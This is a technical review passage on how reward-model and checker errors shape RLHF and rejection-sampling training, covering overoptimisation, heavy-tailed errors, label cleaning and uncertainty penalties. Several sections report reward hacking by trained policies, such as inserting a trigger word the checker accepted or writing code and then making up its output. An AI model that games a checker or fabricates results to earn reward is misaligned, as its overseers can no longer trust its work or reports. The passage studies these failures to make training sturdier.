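OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). If every pair had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently at the same rate, that error rate would be about 16%. In practice, annotators disagree more on some pairs than on others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a response that puts a meeting at the wrong time, which nearly everyone rejects, with a choice between practical help and sympathy, on which reasonable people differ.

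Fitting a reward model also adds variation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, scored the same responses with ten reward models that shared their training data and settings. On each of four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2 points. In a Bradley-Terry model, 88% of people prefer a response that scores 2 points higher than another.

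Some of this spread could be harmless, because Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's scores with an arbitrary offset. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to measuring uncertainty with groups of reward models in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. Banerjee and colleagues had already checked for this and found that the score gaps between preferred and rejected responses, where the offset cancels out, also varied widely. Differences in scale might still explain part of that variation.

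The ten models also shared one frozen network and differed only in their output layers, so their disagreement can't reveal any error in the shared network. Ten separately trained networks might disagree more.

Xu and colleagues avoided the offset problem by training a reward model to compare two responses directly and to estimate how far each pair lies from its training data. The further away a pair was, the more often the model ranked it wrongly. On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead reward models, the model was right only 44.9% of the time. Random errors alone would leave accuracy at or above 50%, so the model must have been favouring some feature of the worse responses.

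### How training finds overrated responses

If 16 equally good responses have scores with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average error is close to zero, but the top-scored response is overrated by about $1.77\sigma$. This rises to $2.5\sigma$ with 100 responses and $3.2\sigma$ with 1,000. If true quality varies as much as the errors do, half of the top response's lead is error.

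Policy-gradient training makes the same selection gradually. The optimal policy weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, so if the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, its responses are overrated by $\sigma^2/\beta$ on average. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 2.5 points, or five standard deviations. Only about one in 3.5 million of the reference model's responses is overrated by at least that much.

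By the same formula, true quality rises by $s^2/\beta$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality under the reference model. Errors of this kind therefore inflate the score without making the policy worse. In experiments, however, optimising a reward model too hard does make the policy worse, which is called overoptimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the standard demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised policies against the proxies. The proxy score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain under reinforcement learning followed

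$$d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies reached higher true scores. Adding a KL penalty to the reward had much the same effect as stopping early, because it didn't measurably improve the true score at a given KL divergence.

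A likely reason for the fall in the true score is that the proxy's errors grew as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Human disagreement can't explain the fall, since one network made all the labels. Normally distributed errors unrelated to quality can't explain it either, because the true score would have kept rising despite them.

### When a KL penalty protects

How much a KL penalty helps depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model while being no better than it.

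The construction moves 1% of the policy's probability to responses with enormous scores and leaves the rest alone. The table compares how much the policy must change to raise the average proxy reward when scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and when the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^2$.

| Rise in average proxy reward | Least KL divergence, normal scores | KL divergence that suffices, heavy-tailed scores |
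|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 0.21 |

If the scores are normally distributed, the KL penalty soon outweighs the reward, but if they are heavy-tailed, raising the reward a thousandfold only triples the penalty. No value of $\beta$ is then high enough to stop the policy from pursuing extreme scores. If those scores are errors, 99% of the responses are as good as before and the other 1% are no better than average.

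Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty leads to ever higher true quality. They also searched for text that existing reward models score highly, and found scores consistent with light tails. A reward model with bounded scores can't have heavy tails.

Light tails aren't enough to make a reward safe, however, because the reassuring result also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. The alarming result shows only that certain policies exist, and training may not find them. In the first row of the table, the enormous scores belong to responses that the reference model writes about once in 250,000 attempts. Training might never sample one unless milder versions of the same error lead towards it.

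### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues tested which repeated errors a policy finds. In arithmetic experiments, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with four responses per question and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker. The accuracy figures in the table come from Gupta and Joshi.

| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final accuracy |
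| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stalls |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy ends at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the perfect checker |

False rejections did little lasting harm because the policy could stop using the rejected format, after which the checker made no more mistakes. False acceptances instead train the policy to produce more of the answers that the checker wrongly accepts. By about step 50, a checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave. Nearly all responses then earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from.

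The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned a different habit with each. With "Certainly", it put the word in front of mostly correct working. With "python", it wrote code and then made up the output. In one example, the right answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.05. Careful arithmetic earned no more reward than made-up output, and the policy lost the ability to do it.

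According to Gupta and Joshi, the drop in accuracy tracked how often the trigger appeared before training multiplied by the advantage it gave. This matches the policy gradient, which weights a group of responses by its probability times its advantage. Suppose a policy solves 20% of problems and 5% of its responses contain a trigger that always earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.24, so the trigger has an advantage of 0.76 and a weight of 0.038. If only one response in a million contained the trigger, its weight would be about 0.0000008. It would then appear about once in 3,900 steps at the 256 responses per step that Egashira and colleagues used.

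The advantage of using the trigger can also disappear during training. If the trigger works only half the time and the answers containing it are otherwise wrong, those answers earn an average reward of 0.5. This is more than the policy earns from honest attempts when it solves 20% of problems, but less once it solves 60%. Egashira and colleagues found that a policy did not exploit a trigger that worked half the time.

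A checker's initial error rate therefore predicts little. In the example with a 5% trigger, the checker accepts only about 5% of wrong answers at the start, so its $J$ is about 0.95. Egashira and colleagues also found that accuracy could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but only stalled when it accepted them on both sides, even though that is a higher error rate. This is probably because a policy unsure of the exact answer does best to aim for the middle of the accepted range, which is the right answer when near misses on both sides are accepted.

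### Errors nobody planted

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that these errors were artificial, and looks instead at wrong programs that a widely used set of unit tests already accepts. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes natural errors of several kinds, and their effects differ just as much:

- A language model serving as judge accepted stock openings of an argument as if they were answers. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:".
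- With another judge, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.
- Leaky unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20.

A policy can give an empty response to any prompt, so if the judge accepts empty responses, the policy can learn a habit that works on every prompt. Gaps in unit tests differ from one programming task to the next, so a policy that exploits them learns much less that it can reuse on other tasks.

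Networks that score reasoning step by step, which are closer to the reward models used in RLHF, show the effect too. When researchers trained a policy against one of these networks and then rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that share had depended on wording.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Whether a wrong score matters depends on where it moves the policy's probability. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked this out for a simplified setting with one prompt, a finite list of responses and exact gradients. The policy's logits are linear in fixed features of each response. If the features of different responses are unrelated, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

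$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward and $V$ is its current average. A response attracts probability if it scores above average, and it does so faster if it is already common. This leads to five kinds of error:

| Error in the proxy reward | Effect on true reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because the policy can settle on it |
| A bad but common response scores above average, though below the best one | Harmful, because it slows progress |
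| A response has the wrong score, but one below the initial average | Usually benign |
| A very rare response has the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response, more common than the best one, gets a low score | Beneficial |

The third kind is usually benign. The average proxy reward only rises in this setting, so a response that starts below average stays below average and loses probability. The exception is an error about the best response, because training then makes that response less likely.

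The result for rare responses holds only for a limited time. The proof needs the responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts, so doubling the training time squares the main factor in how rare they must be. Fixed errors on responses that the policy almost never writes are therefore safe to ignore in a short run, but not necessarily in a long one.

### The mediocre-response trap

An error in the reward model can speed up learning. Suppose the best response has a probability of 1% and a reward of 1, and a mediocre one has a probability of 20% and a reward of 0.8. The other 79% is divided among many bad responses with a reward of −1, so the average reward is −0.62. The best response has the larger advantage, 1.62 against 1.42. But each response's logit changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre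 one. The mediocre response's logit therefore rises nearly 18 times as fast, and the best response becomes less likely at first.

Soon the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time. The average reward approaches 0.8, so the best response has an advantage of only 0.2, and the policy rarely samples it. Reward variance is close to zero, and training stalls as it does with a reward model that barely separates the responses.

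Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. The average reward starts at −0.98, and only the best response scores above it, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues ran this comparison with the same three reward values, and the policy trained with the wrong reward reached the best response sooner. The difference grew as the best response became rarer.

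They proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough, but the guaranteed delay is more modest relative to the training time without the trap. If the best response has initial probability $p$, escaping the trap takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ time, while training without the trap takes at most on the order of $1/p$. For a one-in-a-million response, the ratio of these bounds is about 3, ignoring constants. The real delay may be longer, since the first figure is only a lower bound.

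The proof also treats responses as unrelated, which is rarely true of text. A half-finished solution to a math problem shares most of its steps with the complete one, so making the first more likely can also make the second more likely. Shang and colleagues show that a mediocre response need not block progress if its features resemble those of the best response, but can block it permanently if the features point in opposite directions.

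In practice, this matters most for partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two formatting instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well. In some uneven cases, however, the model learned both instructions with partial credit and failed to with the stricter reward. If the policy almost never follows both instructions, the stricter reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

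### Predicting which reward model will work

Developers usually compare reward models by their ranking accuracy, which counts every mistake equally. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking if the worse response still scores below the policy's average. For example, suppose a policy's responses score 0 on average, and the reward model gives −1 to the better of two responses and −0.5 to the worse one. Training won't make either response more likely, so harm-aware accuracy doesn't count this as an error.

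To test the measure, they trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, pairing each with 13 reward models and running each pair three times. ArmoRM again stood in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to write didn't consistently help. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, was much less informative than accuracy on the training prompts.

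By definition, harm-aware accuracy counts the example as correct whether the better response is mediocre or excellent, because a ranking doesn't show how good that response is. The better response's low score is harmless or even useful if the response is mediocre, but if the response is excellent, training will suppress what the policy should learn.

### Acting on uncertainty

If a reward model repeats the same errors, one option is to trust it less where it is likely to be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty on each response by the variance of its scores from ten reward models, so the policy is penalised more for favouring responses that the models disagree about. When a response becomes rarer, the KL term adds to the reward instead, so the policy also gains by avoiding uncertain responses.

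They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO for each of seven combinations of policy and reward. With GPT-2 and the ten-part reward model, average true reward did not differ significantly, at 0.34 with the method and 0.31 with ordinary PPO. But the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model fell from 29% to 5%. In the other six combinations, the share fell by 5 to 29 percentage points, with no significant change in average reward.

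A stronger penalty may explain much of this. The variances averaged more than 4 on the benchmarks, so the new method probably penalized the GPT-2 policies several times as heavily for moving away from the starting model. Policies that stay close to that model vary less. Comparing the method with ordinary PPO under an equally strong constant penalty would settle the question. The other six combinations also provide little evidence about repeated errors, because the reward there was a fresh random draw from a range given by a language model.

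Xu and colleagues instead send the most uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge, DeepSeek-R1. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark above, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of comparisons raised accuracy from 87.3% to 89.2%, while sending the same number at random raised it only to 87.5%. They used the combined judgements to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with RLOO. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, was 28.1% without the judge, 29.8% with the most uncertain 18% of comparisons sent to the judge, and 28.5% with a similar number sent at random. The difference is small, but this approach replaces some wrong scores, whereas a stronger penalty only limits their influence.

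### Cleaning the labels

Another option is to remove the errors before fitting the reward model. Pan and colleagues' CleanRM applies the backward correction from the previous section to the labels, but gives each response its own error rates, the chance that a good response was labeled bad and the chance that a bad one was labeled good. It learns these rates from a small set of trusted labels, adjusting its estimates until the corrected labels match the trusted ones on responses with similar content. If the estimated rates are right, the loss used to train the reward model equals, on average, the loss on clean labels.

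Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets at rates that varied by response and kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model predicts the true labels less accurately than always predicting their average would.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
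|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best competing method | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

The policy also improved. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on the uncorrected reward model scored 0.67, 0.29 and 0.60 on three safety tests. With CleanRM, it scored 0.79, 0.52 and 0.75, compared with 0.75, 0.44 and 0.68 for the best competing method.

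This is good evidence that cleaner labels lead to a better policy, but real annotators' errors may be harder to correct. The artificial error rates came from another reward model's predictions, so they followed a pattern that a similar network could learn. The labels applied to single responses, whereas most RLHF data consists of comparisons. Trusted labels are also only possible where there is a right answer, and in Pan and colleagues' example of practical help versus sympathy, an expert's label would be just another opinion.

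### Splitting the score among tokens

A single score for a whole response doesn't show how much each part contributed, so several methods divide the score among the tokens. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can amplify the reward model's errors. A common way to measure a part's contribution is to change that part and see how the score changes. Suppose a 100-token response in five sentences scores 2 points, so an average token contributes 0.02 points and an average sentence 0.4. If each change also shifts the reward model's error by about 0.1, that shift is five times the average token's contribution but a quarter of the average sentence's.

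Their method therefore divides the score among sentences first, then among the tokens within each sentence, and keeps the token weights within limits. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o-mini, the result beat ordinary RLHF about 53% of the time and lost 36.5% of the time. With aggressive learning rates and KL settings, early training was more likely to become unstable when the score was divided only among tokens, and stayed comparatively stable when it was divided only among sentences.

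At normal settings, though, finer credit assignment did no visible harm. The token-only version ended with a higher reward than the sentence-only version. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons against the full method, the token-only version lost by about 49% to 42%, and the sentence-only version lost by 54.5% to 35.4%. The main comparisons don't vary the amount of error in the reward model, so the link between token-level instability and reward noise rests mostly on the argument about relative size.

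## Rejection sampling under noisy rewards

Rejection sampling trains the policy to imitate its own best-scored responses and discards the rest. It uses only the order of the rewards, so their scale mostly doesn't matter. Errors that rank a worse response first still matter, and two direct tests of how well the method tolerates them reached different conclusions. The tests compared it with different algorithms and used different amounts of noise, which probably explains the disagreement.

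### A policy gradient with weights of 0 and 1

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2023) describes a simple version of rejection sampling for RLHF, called reward-ranked fine-tuning. In each round, the program draws a batch of prompts, samples $K$ responses to each from the current policy and scores them. It then fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scored response to each prompt, using ordinary supervised training. When the reward is only right or wrong, developers often keep every correct response instead and call the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT).

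Imitating a response means raising its log-probability, and the gradient of that log-probability is the score function $\psi(y)$. The first step on fresh samples is therefore

$$\sum_i w_i\,\psi(y_i), \qquad w_i = 1 \text{ if kept, } 0 \text{ if discarded}$$

RLOO has the same form, with $R_i - \bar R$ in place of $w_i$, multiplied by a constant. Rejection sampling is therefore a policy gradient without a baseline, and no response gets a negative weight.

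With a right-or-wrong reward, the weight equals the reward, so the average step follows the exact gradient of the success rate. For the best of $K$, take a response that outscores a share $u$ of the policy's responses. It beats the other $K-1$ samples with probability $u^{K-1}$, and any of the $K$ samples could be the winner, so the average step is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K u^{K-1}\,\psi(y)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient for a reward of $K u^{K-1}$, which depends only on a response's rank. With $K = 4$, the best response gets a reward of 4 and a median one gets 0.5. With $K = 32$, a response at the 90th percentile gets 1.2 and a median one gets almost zero.

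After the first step, the policy has moved away from the one that wrote the samples, and the match is no longer exact. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, describe where fine-tuning leads if all the samples come from the starting model and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The target is the starting model with the rejected responses removed:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\,v(x,y)$$

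where $v$ is 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the others. The accepted responses keep their relative probabilities.

### What the selection ignores

Suppose response $y_1$ has the highest reward in its group, and let $f$ be any strictly increasing function. Then $f(r(y_1)) > f(r(y_j))$ for every other response $y_j$, so $y_1$ is still selected. Applying $f$ to the rewards therefore changes none of the weights and none of the updates in the run, even if $f$ differs from prompt to prompt.

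Multiplying the rewards by ten, or adding eight points to every response to one prompt, doesn't change how the responses to each prompt are ranked. Neither change affects rejection sampling, so it needs no reward normalisation. A reward model that exaggerates large gaps also does no harm if it ranks the responses correctly.

One exception is a variant, mentioned by Dong and colleagues, that samples one response per prompt and keeps the best-scored responses in the whole batch. Offsets between prompts then determine which responses are kept, so they mainly rank within prompts.

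The other exception is a KL penalty. Dong and colleagues allow for one by ranking responses by $r - \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which makes the ranking depend on the reward scale again. With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose response A has a reward of 1.0 and a log-ratio of 8, and B has a reward of 0.5 and a log-ratio of 1. After the penalty, A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.4, so B ranks higher. If both rewards double, A ranks higher, with 1.2 to B's 0.9.

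Ahmadian and colleagues found that RAFT did worse than RLOO under a strong KL penalty. With two responses per prompt and $\beta$ between 0.25 and 1, RAFT reached a lower reward and moved further from the reference model. RAFT's 0-or-1 weights may be the reason. At the optimum of the penalised objective, every response to a prompt has the same reward once the KL penalty is subtracted. RLOO's advantages shrink to zero as the policy approaches this optimum, but RAFT still trains on the top response in each group with a weight of 1, however small its lead.

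### How often noise selects the wrong response

If two responses differ in true reward by $\Delta$ and each reward has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the noises has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$. The worse response comes first with probability

$$q = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a gap of 1, that is 24% at $\sigma = 1$ and 41% at $\sigma = 3$.

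To see the effect on training, write $\psi_1$ for the score function of the better response and $\psi_2$ for that of the worse one. Rejection sampling follows $\psi_1$ when it ranks them correctly and $\psi_2$ otherwise, so its average step for this pair is

$$\frac{\psi_1+\psi_2}{2} + (1-2q)\,\frac{\psi_1-\psi_2}{2}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the rewards and averages to zero over many pairs. The second term favours the better response, and misranking shrinks it by a factor of $1-2q$.

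With two responses, RLOO's step is $\frac{R_1-R_2}{2}(\psi_1-\psi_2)$. Zero-mean noise doesn't change the average step, but for a reward gap of 1 it increases the step's typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2\sigma^2}$. Adam divides by the typical size, so RLOO's useful progress per step also falls. The last column of the table shows this for batches in which noise dominates the gradient, and RLOO loses less in cleaner batches.

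| Noise $\sigma$ | Worse response first | Useful step left, rejection sampling | Useful step left, RLOO with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 24% | 52% | 58% |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 44% | 11% | 14% |

Reward noise hurts rejection sampling only slightly more than RLOO here, but rejection sampling has higher variance even with exact rewards because of the term $(\psi_1+\psi_2)/2$. If the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward and noise dominates the gradient, then with exact rewards rejection sampling needs about twice as many samples as RLOO to reach the same relative accuracy. At $\sigma = 3$, it needs about three times as many.

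### Two tests with different results

Dong and colleagues suspected that RAFT would be more robust to reward noise than PPO. They tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. One test added normal noise with $\sigma = 1$ to every reward. The other two added noise that also had a bias between −0.75 and 1, either to all responses to a random 20% of prompts or to a random 20% of individual responses. With noise, PPO learned much more slowly and reached a lower true reward, while RAFT stayed closer to its noise-free run.

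Ahmadian and colleagues compared RAFT with RLOO after adding unbiased normal noise to the rewards, with $\sigma$ of 1, 3 or 5. Both methods achieved lower true reward with the noise, but RAFT's dropped far more at $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 5$.

| | Test against PPO (2023) | Test against RLOO (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 32 for RAFT, 1 for PPO | Not stated, 2 or 4 in other experiments |
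| Noise | $\sigma = 1$, with bias in two of three cases | $\sigma = 1$, 3 or 5, no bias |
| Rival's baseline | A critic, with uncentred rewards | Mean reward of the other responses |
| Steadier method | RAFT | RLOO |

Ahmadian and colleagues write that they added the noise "for each prompt", but it must have differed between responses to the same prompt, because both RLOO and RAFT lost reward. A single random number shared by all responses to a prompt would have had no effect, since it cancels in RLOO's leave-one-out baseline and doesn't change RAFT's ranking.

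Sampling more responses per prompt raises the best score considerably. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, the starting model's best of 8 scored 2.48 on average and its best of 32 scored 3.43. If the scores for a prompt are roughly normal, that difference implies a standard deviation of about 1.5. The next table uses this figure to estimate how far the selected response's true reward exceeds the policy's average.

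| Noise $\sigma$ | Best of 2 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.9 |

With 32 responses and $\sigma = 1$, the kept responses are still far better than average, as Dong and colleagues argue. Even at $\sigma = 5$, the best of 32 would beat the best of 2 chosen without noise. If Ahmadian and colleagues used two or four responses, RAFT could tolerate much less noise. Their reward model had its own scale, so $\sigma = 3$ may not be the same amount of noise relative to the rewards in both experiments.

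PPO was also at a disadvantage in the noise tests. Dong and colleagues usually subtract 4.82 from this reward model's scores so that PPO's rewards start near zero, but they didn't do so in these tests. An offset of that size adds a variance of $4.82^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\psi\|^2$ until the critic learns it, about 23 times what the noise adds. The noise-free PPO run had the same offset, so the offset alone can't explain why noise hurt, but it could have made the critic easier to disrupt.

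PPO's single response per prompt is probably more important. When noise raises all the rewards for a prompt by one point, a single response gives PPO no way to separate that shift from a better response. RAFT, RLOO and GRPO avoid this problem by comparing responses to the same prompt. The test against PPO is therefore good evidence for making such comparisons, but weak evidence for replacing rewards with 0-or-1 weights. The test against RLOO isolates the effect of those weights better, and its results favour keeping the size of the rewards. Both papers report the results only as curves, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

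### What a faulty checker lets through

With a right-or-wrong reward, rejection sampling learns from whatever the checker accepts. Let $p$ again be the policy's success rate, and FP and FN the checker's rates of false acceptance and false rejection. If the policy learns to match the accepted responses exactly, its odds of success change from $p/(1-p)$ to

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}$$

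If a checker randomly reverses 20% of its verdicts, each round of rejection sampling multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. A policy that starts at 20% correct would reach 50%, then 80%, then 94%. The factor exceeds 1 exactly when $J$ is positive, so random errors slow or reverse rejection sampling under the same conditions as they do policy-gradient training.

False acceptances and false rejections affect the training set differently, even when $J$ is the same. Consider a policy with a 20% success rate and two checkers, both with $J = 0.3$. If the checker rejects 70% of correct responses and accepts no wrong ones, only 6% of the samples are kept, but all of them are correct. If it accepts 70% of wrong responses and rejects no correct ones, one round raises the success rate only to 26%.

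Precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, is therefore the figure to check before rejection sampling. *HardTestGen* (He, Choi et al., 2025) measured it for unit tests by comparing their results with those of programming-contest judges. Among programs that passed TACO, an existing set of tests, 96% were correct on the easiest problems, but only 18% on the hardest when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the programs. For the hardest problems, a training set filtered with those tests would consist mostly of wrong programs. HardTestGen's own tests, some of which target slow or careless solutions, raised precision on these problems from 18% to 56%.

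He and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 5,000 of its own responses to programming problems, one per problem. The table shows the share of 105 test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in ten.

| Training responses | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Passed the tests | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Chosen at random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
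| Failed the tests | 34.0% | 54.9% |

Correct responses gave the best results of the three training sets, which supports the view that rejection sampling needs a good checker. The evidence is limited, because the lead over failed responses was only two points with one attempt per problem and about five problems with ten attempts. Even training on correct responses lowered single-attempt accuracy, so the fine-tuning itself may have hurt performance.

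GRPO also did better with better tests. Qwen3-4B scored 37.0% on a single attempt after GRPO training with TACO's tests and 39.4% with HardTestGen's. These experiments don't show which method a poor checker harms more.

### Errors that win every time

Ranking does not protect against errors that the reward model makes repeatedly. In an early experiment by Dong and colleagues, the reward model mistakenly favoured emoji and the "#" symbol, and the policy soon put them at random places in its responses. The researchers noticed that the selected responses had become less varied, then cleaned or deleted the affected ones. Rejection sampling makes this repair easier because people can inspect the training texts before each update. They still have to recognise the error, and false claims are harder to recognise than stray symbols.

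Dong and colleagues also ran a small version of the overoptimisation experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, using RAFT and PPO. The true score again rose and then fell with both methods. With a 124-million-parameter proxy, RAFT's true score peaked higher than PPO's but then dropped sharply. The decline was much smaller with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy.

How far rejection sampling can chase an error depends on the number of rounds. Choosing the best of $n$ responses from a fixed model gives a KL divergence from that model of at most

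$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 128$, this limit is only 3.9, but repeated rounds remove it. If the policy fits the selected responses perfectly each time, $t$ rounds with $K$ responses are equivalent to choosing the best of $K^t$ from the starting model. Three rounds with 32 responses are therefore equivalent to choosing the best of 32,768. With so many candidates, the top response is more likely to rank first because of an error in its reward.

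In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) try to correct the reward model instead. Their method, PET, repeatedly selects the highest-scoring of $n$ responses under the current reward model and trains the reward model to lower that response's score relative to those of ordinary responses. A second term in the loss keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. A response therefore tends to keep a high score only if the comparisons support it.

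The PET experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and 1-billion-parameter Pythia models. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred the selected summary to one written by a person.

| Reward model | Best of 16 | Best of 32 | Best of 64 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Pessimistic | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

The starting model won 25.6% of comparisons, so correcting the reward model helped at least as much as selecting among 64 summaries with the ordinary reward model. But this experiment only selected responses and didn't fine-tune the policy on them, so a small error could still grow over several rounds of training.

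PPO without a KL penalty was a harsher test. It won only 7.2% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model, where its KL divergence reached 193, but 40.8% with the pessimistic one. This is strong evidence that the correction removed errors PPO could exploit, at least for this task. With a KL penalty, however, PPO won more often with the ordinary reward model (40.2%) than with the pessimistic one (36.0%).

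### The cost of discarding failures

Without a baseline, rejection sampling has higher gradient variance, especially on prompts the policy usually solves. Suppose a policy solves a prompt with probability $p$ and the size of the score function is unrelated to the reward. Rejection sampling gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones a weight of 0, so the mean squared weight is $p$. Subtracting the average reward would reduce it to $p(1-p)$. When the gradient is mostly noise, the variance without a baseline is therefore about $1/(1-p)$ times as high. This ratio is 1.1 at a success rate of 10% and 100 at 99%, where the method reinforces nearly everything the policy writes.

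In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments with unaltered rewards, RLOO had a higher win rate than RAFT in all six comparisons. Its average lead was 5.3 points with two responses per prompt and 2.4 points with four.

Filtered fine-tuning can come much closer to policy-gradient methods. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained two models on a large collection of mathematics problems with four responses per prompt. They also tested RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping because each batch is used for several updates. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

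| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

Xiong and colleagues didn't add noise to the rewards, so their results apply only to training with a good checker. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations and then slowed down, as its policy lost variety much sooner than GRPO's. Raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% kept the Llama policy more varied and improved its later progress.

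The missing baseline may explain part of that loss of variety. When all four responses to a prompt are correct, GRPO makes no update, but RAFT++ reinforces all four. These updates cancel on average, but each batch makes the responses it contains more likely in the next one. The policy can therefore lose variety by chance, even though the checker gives every correct response the same reward.

Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO outperforms plain REINFORCE mostly because it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong. Removing those prompts improved REINFORCE, which used rewards of 1 and −1 without a baseline. But subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives those prompts zero weight, and this didn't raise the reward, so their explanation is incomplete.

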